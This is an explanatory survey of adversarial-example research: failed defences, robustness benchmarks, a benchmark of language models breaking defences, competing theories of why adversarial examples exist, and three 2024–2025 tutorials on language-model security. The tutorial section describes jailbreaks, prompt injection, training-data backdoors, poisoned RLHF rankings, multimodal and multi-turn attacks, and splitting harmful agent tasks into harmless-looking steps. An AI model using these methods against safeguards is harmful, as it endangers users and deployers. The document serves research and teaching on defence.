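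Carlini's 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* used ICLR 2018 as its case study. He granted that the defences' inventors had made a serious effort to evaluate them, since evaluation took up about half of a typical paper. He then showed their mistake by changing one line of code. An ordinary test runs the model on `x_test`, the test images, but a robustness test has to run it on `A(x_test, model)`, where A is the attack. Because the attack takes the model as an input, a fixed set of adversarial examples is not enough. His slides on which defences work named adversarial training as the first class and left the second blank.

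Carlini ended by comparing the field with cryptography. Cryptographers would call a cipher broken if somebody raised an attacker's chance of success from, say, 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, a good defence still lets about half the attacks through, and researchers call it broken when all of them succeed. He concluded that the field resembled cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory.

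That year Carlini also helped write the fullest guide to the method, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, with Athalye, Mądry, Goodfellow and five others. The paper asks researchers to state claims that an experiment could refute, and then to try as hard as possible to refute them. It rejects the excuse that the attacker might not know about the defence. A defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

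The guide also has a long checklist, which begins with a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Some items would have exposed the rounded classifier. One is to try an attack that doesn't use gradients. Another is to put the non-differentiable step in front of an undefended model and confirm that the attack still succeeds. If PGD can't fool a model known to be weak, the attack is at fault. The checklist also recommends counting a picture as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, which Kolter and Mądry had not done in their notes.

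Carlini and his co-authors warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, do not.

### Thirteen more broken defences

A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether evaluation had improved. They estimated that it had in one sense, with the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rising from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked 13 defences chosen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, they broke every one, reducing its accuracy to well below the published figure, and found that most added no robustness.

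Tramèr and colleagues present the study as a tutorial. They describe each defence and suggest that readers consider how they would attack it before reading on. They then report their first guesses, their failed attempts and the successful attack. Many of the chapters end with exercises. Earlier papers had mostly shown only the finished attack, which gave readers little help in developing new ones.

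Some defences failed in the same way as those of 2018. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that a tiny change to the picture makes the scores jump. Its inventors had deliberately disrupted the gradient in this way, and they reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. The same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding k-Winners Take All had made the network less robust. Another defence ended with the function log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the computed gradient unstable, and removing this function broke the defence.

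Other inventors had tested their defences with attacks that pursued the wrong objective. One defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, gives each category its own detector. When the classifier labels a picture "cat", the cat detector must confirm the label. The inventors' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong detector already scored highest, so it could end up raising the ship detector's score on a picture that the classifier labelled a cat. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong category at a time and fooled the classifier and the matching detector together, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

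Tramèr and colleagues conclude from such cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". All the techniques they needed already existed, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They needed skill to work out what a particular defence does and to choose an objective that truly corresponds to a successful attack.

The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the score of 13 out of 13 is not a failure rate for the whole field. However, they made the selection before they knew the results, and they reported on every defence they selected. Carlini also worked on the 2018 re-test, the guide and this study, so much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. But the attack code is public, and the inventors of 12 of the 13 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

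### Why instruction was not enough

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". Only three of the 13 defence papers lacked an adaptive attack. But he was worried because the defences failed for the same reasons as earlier ones, even though their inventors had argued at length that they were not masking gradients.

He suggests three causes. Good evaluation is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. There were too few expert reviewers for the 50 to 100 defence papers that each big conference was receiving, so a few papers were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't spot a weak attack. And inventors have little reason to look for strong attacks, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

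Teaching can help with the first cause and perhaps the second, but not the third, and it may even give inventors a way to look careful. Carlini had already complained in a 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, of "cargo cult evaluations" that go through the motions of a security test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had similarly begun to treat the absence of all five warning signs as proof that a defence wasn't spoiling gradients. Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues argue that they don't.

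Carlini also blames reviewers for rewarding large claims. In his experience, they rejected careful defences against a restricted attacker and accepted defences that claimed high accuracy against every attack, though those claims were usually wrong. This is one experienced attacker's impression, and he gives no figures for it. But it fits the 2020 results, in which the defences' designers had learned to include an adaptive attack but hadn't found a strong one.

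By 2022 Carlini sounded more exasperated. In his slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he contrasted the field with the AES cipher, which he called basically perfect after less than six years, and complained that researchers were still publishing defences "broken by undergrads". He did see progress in knowing how to evaluate a defence correctly, "if you try hard", and was surprised by how well certified robustness now worked on ImageNet. But he had come to doubt that much of the research addressed a real attacker, and asked for more work on practical systems.

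### Standard attacks and the RobustBench ranking

If inventors have little reason to attack their own defences, someone else can run the attacks. RobustBench does this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack includes versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and a gradient-free attack that tries random square patches. Inventors can therefore no longer raise their scores by choosing a poor step size or too few steps.

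This seems to contradict the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench addresses this by restricting the models it tests, which must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients, so they exclude most defences of the type that failed in 2018. RobustBench argues in its FAQ that, under these restrictions, one can estimate robustness accurately, mostly without adaptive attacks. It still welcomes adaptive attacks from outsiders, partly in case people start designing defences to beat AutoAttack, and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

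The restriction seems a sensible trade-off, though it excludes randomised defences that work but lack a proof.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, where attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The best, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered photographs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead puts first a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which reached about 74%. Both networks still misclassify roughly a quarter of the photographs under attack. The newest of the 98 models dates from 2024, so progress on this test seems to have slowed.

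Perfect accuracy may not be the right goal. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. From a small test on people, they estimated that human accuracy under the same attacks also levels off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their original labels. The best network is about 15 points below that level.

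Bunzel complains that papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would have scored. The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary one, which gets 99.5% of them right. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes weaknesses in the defences that survive adaptive attacks. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and certificates usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

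### Can language models do the re-testing?

Expert attackers are scarce, so a language model that could do their job would help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measure how well language models break defences for image classifiers. They presented it at ICML in July 2025, in the session *Oral 5A Safety and Security*.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the test in an earlier version of the paper. They started from 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 diverse defences with public code. They got only 46 of these to run, and the others often failed because their software was out of date. The 46 defences gave 51 implementations. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin wrote at Google in 2020, which rewrites published defences in short, clean code. The model receives a defence's code and 1,000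 pictures, and it succeeds if its altered pictures reduce the defence's accuracy by more than half.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Anthropic develops the Claude models. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what language models can now do.

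Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which show where the models got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to accept an image and return probabilities in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22 of them, made a useful FGSM step on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. When a defence's obfuscated gradients pointed the wrong way, the model never found the right fix. Supplying the published paper on how to break a defence made no significant difference.

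The gap between the exercises and the real defences also matters for human students. The course presents each defence in readable code, so a student can concentrate on attacking it. Real research code is messier, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Athalye and colleagues had the same trouble with the ICLR 2018 defences, which took them five times as long to rebuild as to attack. Clean exercises prepare a student for the attack, which in that case was about a sixth of the work.

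## Why adversarial examples exist: the explanations students are given

Researchers built and broke these defences without agreeing on why adversarial examples exist. They have attributed them to the networks, the training data, optimising for accuracy and the geometry of high-dimensional space, and each explanation suggests a different solution. Some courses teach one explanation as the answer, some teach several, and some teach none.

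### Networks that are too linear

After Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, researchers first guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity in deep networks, along with overfitting to the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier is vulnerable because many tiny changes to the input, each aligned with a weight, add up to a large change in the output, as in Kolter and Mądry's linear example. The paper argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. A ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero.

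If networks are nearly linear, the single step of FGSM should be enough to fool them. On MNIST digits, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, it caused errors on 99.9% of images for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. Linearity would also explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others, because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

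But linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples. If it did, no attack could do much better than FGSM, yet the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM and classified nothing correctly under PGD. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption more directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper found that a picture and its FGSM copy lie on different pieces. The path between them was also less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope, and Goodfellow's argument only needs the slope to stay roughly the same.

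### Too little data

Mądry and Kolter devoted the last part of their 2018 tutorial to how robust learning differs from ordinary learning. Mądry began with the puzzle that an ordinarily trained network does almost as well on test pictures as on training pictures, but an adversarially trained one does far worse on attacked test pictures than on attacked training pictures. The usual remedies for overfitting don't seem to help. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, reported that a network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack and still get only 47% of attacked test pictures right.

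They explained the gap with a simple distribution. Each example is a list of d numbers. One class has a fixed pattern, the other has the same pattern with every sign reversed, and each number also carries random noise. Suppose d is 10,000, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner who has seen a single example can use its numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but that noise is independent of the noise in a new example, so most of it cancels over the 10,000 numbers and the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

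The best attack changes every number in the direction that lowers the classifier's margin. This stops the noise in the weights from cancelling, so the attack exploits the noise as well as the pattern. A typical new example has a margin of about 10,000. If the attacker can change each number by 0.25, the attack reduces the margin by about 10,200, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights contain much less noise, and the same attack reduces the margin by only about 3,800 and hardly ever succeeds.

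Schmidt and colleagues prove that this averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. They also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method does better than chance under attack. For a fixed ε, an input with 100 times as many numbers therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples. The attacker in the proof uses only one fixed change per class, so the result doesn't depend on a clever attack.

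The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples made only of +1s and −1s, some flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 does not. This resembles MNIST, where rounding undoes most of a small attack. The theorem shows that robustness can require more data, but not how much more is needed for photographs. Experiments suggest that photographs do require more. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off at a training-set size where accuracy under attack was still rising.

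### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In Schmidt's example, enough data produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a distribution for which no amount of data produces such a classifier. The label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y 95% of the time. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

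With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the weak features leaves the mean at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06, towards the wrong class moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1.

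A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can be this robust and also nearly perfect on ordinary examples. If a classifier gets a fraction δ of ordinary examples wrong, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples is at most 19% accurate under attack.

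The attack creates examples that also occur naturally. Suppose the label is +1. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for −1, while the strong feature usually still indicates +1. Ordinary examples labelled −1 look like this 5% of the time, whenever their strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier must rely on the weak features in those cases, so it must also rely on them when an attacker has shifted them. The factor of 19 is 95% divided by 5%.

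Mądry summed up the intuition on a slide: in standard training, "all correlation is good correlation". The result also fits the paper's observation that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful.

People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since they recognise animals accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes to pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. The theorem proves only that a trade-off can exist, and they concede that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a real dataset even if ordinary training doesn't find it.

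### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such brittle features in real photographs. They call a feature f useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. The weak features in Tsipras's example are useful but not robust, because the attack changes their average from 0.03 to −0.03.

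To see whether photographs contain features like these, the group built a training set in which nothing else was useful:

1. Train an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it depends on the true class, so that, for instance, every dog gets the target "cat".
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
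4. Label the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, it is now a dog with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
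| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10%. The result for fixed targets is more striking, even though the accuracy is lower, because a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would classify every dog in the test set as a cat. The new network can do well only by using something in the perturbations that is also present in ordinary photographs of cats.

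Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely on predictive patterns that people don't see, and that an attack works by changing those patterns. They argue that, for the network, such a pattern is as legitimate a clue as a tail or a pair of ears. This would make adversarial examples a "human phenomenon", since the network violates a notion of similarity that people chose.

In a second experiment, the group altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network represented it internally almost as it represented a given training photograph. A training set built this way keeps mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a substantially robust network, whereas ordinary training on a set built from an ordinary network's features produced almost no robustness. Since the same training method gave different results on different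 data, the method is not the only source of vulnerability. However, the group needed an adversarially trained network to make the robust data.

Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The group trained five kinds of network on the pictures with fixed targets, which it had made using a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from these pictures.

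### The replies in *Distill*

*Distill*, an online journal, published several replies on 6 August 2019 together with the original group's response. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of features that people do use. In the version with random targets, such traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy, which weakens that result but doesn't eliminate it. The objection is weaker against the version with fixed targets, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

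*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of such features also admits contrived ones, which combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition was too loose, but pointed out that networks trained on such combinations would not have recognised new photographs.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test. He concluded that the experiment behind the 63.3% result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. This makes the result less surprising, since a model's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. Wallace's finding doesn't establish what that information is, and useful features that people don't notice remain a plausible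 answer.

The most important reply was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he trained a network on them with the target labels, it did not become a good classifier. These examples exploit a flaw in one network and reveal nothing about the data, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs.

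In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues thanked the commenters and said that the new experiments had refined their understanding. They had little to retract on Nakkiran's point, because a footnote in their paper cites his examples and allows for other causes. In that footnote, they argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable unless training discourages their use. This claim is more modest than the paper's title, and the evidence supports it much better.

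Researchers still disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network could learn good general representations from them alone, and disputes that they are real in this sense. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories, features and bugs, and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one model's weights.

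### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Another explanation starts from the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's prediction changes. Li's *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) summarises a review of the same name by Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. In most random directions the boundary is far from a typical picture, but in a few directions it is very close.

In high dimensions, a classifier can withstand almost all random noise and still be fooled by a much smaller change in the right direction. Suppose that adding random noise to a picture of 10,000 pixels changes the classifier's answer once in 1,000 tries, and that the decision boundary is flat. If the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σ, the boundary is only about 3.1σ away, while the noise typically moves the picture by 100σ. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore succeed with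 a change about 32 times smaller than the noise.

The boundary also tends to be smooth near the data. Its nearest points lie in similar directions for different pictures, and a single pattern can fool one network on many pictures. Different networks learn similar boundaries, which helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. In their MIT notes, Mądry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 50 independent directions were adversarial. The geometry describes where adversarial examples are and why simple attacks find them, but it explains less about why training leaves the boundary so close in those directions. The review lists as an open question why ordinary networks prefer non-robust features.

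### Features that share space

Recent work offers a reason based on superposition, the storage of more features than a network layer has dimensions. A layer represents each feature as a direction in space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

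Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the interference is small, but an attacker can add many features in the combination that interferes most.

In a small example, a network represents four classes in two dimensions. It stores "cat" and "truck" in opposite directions, and "dog" and "ship" in opposite directions at right angles to the first pair. A picture contains 0.5 units of evidence for cat and 0.4 for dog, so the network classifies it as "cat". An attacker then adds 0.15 units of evidence for truck. This lowers the reading for cat to 0.35, and the network classifies the picture as "dog", even though it still contains more evidence for cat than for any other class. With four dimensions, the four class directions could all be at right angles to each other, and the added truck evidence would not change the reading for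 cat.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they estimated it from the error of a second network trained to separate the stored features. The error was lower for robust classifiers, which suggests less superposition. Their explanation for the relabelled pictures is that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

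Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more cautious claim and test it more precisely. In their toy task, each input belongs to the class with the most evidence. They calculated the best attack from the directions that represent features in the network and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features alike. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

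Stevinson and colleagues' results for real images are less conclusive. They trained image classifiers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a two-dimensional layer, and interference between the classes predicted the pattern of an attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded, so something other than interference between the classes must explain most of the pattern in that case. They say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, which seems right.

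Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of features in the data. Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with them on this point, arguing that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how each network stores it.

### What each explanation implies for defence

| Explanation | Suggested defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Use more nonlinear networks | They are harder to train |
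| Too little data | Collect or generate more examples | The amount needed grows with dimension |
| Accuracy trade-off | Accept lower ordinary accuracy | Users may prefer the more accurate model |
| Non-robust features | Remove them from the data, or train so that they are useless | They help on ordinary pictures |
| Geometry | Move the boundary away from the data and flatten it | Tests cover only the chosen perturbation set |
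| Superposition | Store fewer features per dimension | The network loses capacity |

Adversarial training is consistent with every explanation in the table, so its success doesn't show which one is right. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a version based on FGSM that cut a network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues see adversarial training as correcting a training objective that didn't account for an attacker. Ilyas and colleagues see it as a way to stop a network from using non-robust features, and Gorton and Lewis see it as a way to reduce interference.

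The more specific recommendations are better tests. The case for more data has held up fairly well, since Bartoldson and colleagues achieved high robustness on CIFAR-10 partly by scaling up the training data. The case for more nonlinearity has held up less well, as the failure of k-Winners Take All, with its abrupt jumps, suggests. That failure isn't conclusive, though, because Goodfellow and colleagues meant a different kind of nonlinearity, in networks that respond only near familiar inputs.

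Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps parameters small. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced a network's representation from 29 effective dimensions to 6, and that interference from superposition then predicted attacks much better. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. But those figures describe how the attacks were structured, not how often they succeeded, so it is too early to recommend reducing weight decay.

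### How courses present the explanations

In March 2018, Mądry's MIT students learned about linearity as "one hypothesis", alongside the argument that there is no reason to expect a model trained only for average accuracy to be robust. The slides for the NeurIPS tutorial that December are similarly careful. They state that robust learning "can" need more data and that a trade-off "can" exist, and they don't single out one cause.

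By 2019 Mądry was teaching a definite answer. His slides for a talk that year group together earlier theories that treat adversarial examples as "aberrations". They then present the relabelling experiment with dogs and cats, in which the new network reached 78% accuracy. One takeaway is "Adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data". The slides use this to explain transfer, adversarial training and why robust models need more data. They leave out the paper's footnote about other causes, so a student who saw only this talk would not have expected Nakkiran's examples.

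*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a write-up of Julia Kempe's lectures at a summer school in Les Houches, covers more of the debate. It presents the trade-off example, Schmidt's theorem, robust and non-robust features, and geometric results side by side. This suits theorists, who can compare the assumptions behind each result.

A 2025 course on trustworthy AI, whose slides list Kolter and Mądry's notes among their references, doesn't explain why adversarial examples exist. Its lecture of 8 September lists facts about them, such as that they transfer and that nearly all learned models have them, then moves on to attacks and adversarial training. One slide, which charts the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, reads "We still don't know how to fix this!" The omission matters little to a student who only needs to run an attack or test a defence, because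 PGD works the same way whichever explanation is true. It matters more to someone designing a new defence, who has to decide whether to change the data, the network or the training goal.

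## Language-model security tutorials at NAACL 2024, ACL 2024 and ACL 2025

Between June 2024 and July 2025, researchers gave three tutorials on attacking and defending language models at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, and its North American chapter (NAACL). They mostly taught catalogues of threats, because they had no agreed set of changes that an attacker may make and no attack as standard as PGD, which a student of image robustness could learn and try on almost any classifier.

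### NAACL 2024: threats in training and in use

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) planned *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* as a half-day tutorial for about 300 people. Most of the seven instructors work on language processing or general machine learning. Chaowei Xiao works on trustworthy machine learning and Leon Derczynski on harmful text and the safe use of language models. The tutorial's four main parts, each 35 minutes long, covered threats during training, threats during use, privacy and copyright. Jailbreaks were one topic in the part on threats during use.

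Training-time threats are mostly backdoors. The trigger can be a fixed word or sentence, or it can vary with the message, as when the attacker paraphrases each poisoned example in a certain style. Language models also give attackers new places to interfere. In instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good replies, an attacker can slip in bad pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rank the model's replies, an attacker can falsify the rankings. In his opening slides, *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of LLMs* (2024), Muhao Chen cites an estimate that $60 was enough to poison under 0.01% of a very large training set. The resulting backdoor worked more than 60% of the time.

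Threats during use include jailbreaks, prompt injection and misleading worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that many models run as web services whose components defenders can't access, so defences realistically have to work on inputs and outputs. A company that builds on someone else's chatbot may have no more access to the model than its attackers do. Kolter and Mądry, by contrast, assume a defender who chooses every parameter of the model.

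BackdoorAlign, a defence in Chen's slides, uses a backdoor to protect a model against customers who retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer trains the model to associate a secret prompt with safe answers, then adds that prompt when the model is in use. Safety then depends on the prompt staying secret. In their 2019 evaluation guide, Carlini and others accept secrets only if they are easy to replace and hard to work out, and replacing this prompt would presumably require more training.

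The reading list has 11 works, seven of which have an instructor among their authors. It covers backdoors, privacy, watermarks and ways to document risks, but not image robustness or testing defences with adaptive attacks. The longer bibliography includes a 2023 jailbreak paper that Kolter co-wrote, but omits the 2017 paper on adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues and the 2018 re-test of defences by Athalye and colleagues. A student could therefore have learned about the newest attacks at this tutorial without hearing about the earlier defences that failed.

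### ACL 2024: from the panda to the jailbreak

The second tutorial, on 11 August 2024 in Bangkok, dealt only with adversarial attacks. All eight contributors came from the University of California, Riverside. Four work on security, three on language processing and one on both. They scheduled 75 of the 180 minutes for attacks and 40 for causes and defences together. They referred students to their own survey for a full reading list.

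*Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* borrowed from research on image robustness. Its opening slides show the panda image that a classifier mislabels as a gibbon, and describe adversarial examples as a fundamental weakness that a decade of study had not fixed. They define adversarial attacks as inputs that "appear normal to humans" but make a network misbehave. This definition fits the panda image better than the language-model attacks that were the tutorial's main subject, since the jailbreak shown a few slides later ends in visibly garbled words and punctuation.

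The white-box, grey-box and black-box threat models carry over more easily, because they describe the attacker's access and not the size of the change. The tutorial then sorts attacks by what they target:

- **Text-only attacks** change the words that a language model receives.
- **Multimodal attacks** use another kind of input, such as a picture, alone or together with text.
- **System-level attacks** exploit the way an application connects a model to other software or data.

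The multimodal attacks exploit the fact that developers usually do safety training with text, while a model that also accepts pictures has many more possible inputs. An attacker can put the harmful part of a request in the picture and leave the typed question looking innocent. The slides show this first with an ordinary picture of a forbidden object, then with a picture of a panda altered so that vision models mistake it for that object. The second version again relies on small pixel changes, but an attacker who can upload any picture has little reason to make them unless a filter or a person checks the pictures first.

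The presenters also anticipated the question "Can't we simply google it?" They replied that attacks are not really about extracting information, since an attacker may want a model to adopt a harmful tone or spread propaganda. In their best example, a string of text added to a weak job application makes a recruiter's model recommend hiring the applicant. This is close to the evasion that Biggio and Roli teach, because there is a right answer and the attacker wants a different one. It is also closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, since the victim is the recruiter using the model.

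### ACL 2025: guardrails around a whole application

The third tutorial, in Vienna on 27 July 2025, was meant to cover more than single-prompt attacks. According to the ACL abstract, it would address guardrails for complex dialogue systems. A guardrail is a program or model that checks or directs a language model's inputs and outputs. Most of the ten instructors work on dialogue, language processing or AI safety, and Derczynski again covered security. Seven of the ten, including one intern, worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA. The instructors taught NVIDIA's tools for testing and guarding models but also presented competing ones.

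The tentative ACL schedule gave 55 of the 180 minutes to security and attacks on a model's training. Another 110 went to content moderation, dialogue, multilingual safety and steering a model while it generates text. The website's reading list was still marked "To be added". The schedule had no separate slot for a set of slides on agents, which are models that take actions with software tools.

*Dialogue Rails* (2025) explains how NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails handles an employee's question about sick days. A model first turns the question into a short description, "ask about sick leave policy". The program matches this description to a flow that a developer has written, which in this case searches the personnel documents. The model then writes an answer from the search results. If no flow matches, the model proposes the next step itself.

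Some of the failures these guardrails address involve no attacker. The slides cite Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. They also describe a user who asks about visiting Miami, then about flights there, then about getting a pilot's licence. A curious customer might send the same messages as an attacker. The instructors call leading a chatbot off its topic "sneaky jailbreaking", but concede that even people find it hard to say where a topic ends.

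A real attacker can also spread an attack over several turns of dialogue, approaching the forbidden subject gradually and choosing each message after reading the last reply. A filter that checks messages one at a time may flag none of them. In a comparison that the instructors cite, these multi-turn attacks had the highest success rates.

*Agent Safety* (2025) warns that an agent built on a safe model isn't necessarily safe, since an attacker can split a harmful task into steps that look harmless. A filter trained to recognise hateful or violent text may also miss a command that deletes somebody's files. Ordinary users, as well as malicious ones, can trigger such accidents.

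### The three tutorials compared

| | NAACL 2024 | ACL 2024 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructors' fields** | Mostly language processing and machine learning | Security and language processing, about equally | Mostly dialogue, language processing and AI safety |
| **Order of topics** | Training, use, privacy, copyright, future research | Safety training, text attacks, multimodal attacks, other attacks, causes and defences | Content safety, security, attacks on training, dialogue, languages, steering |
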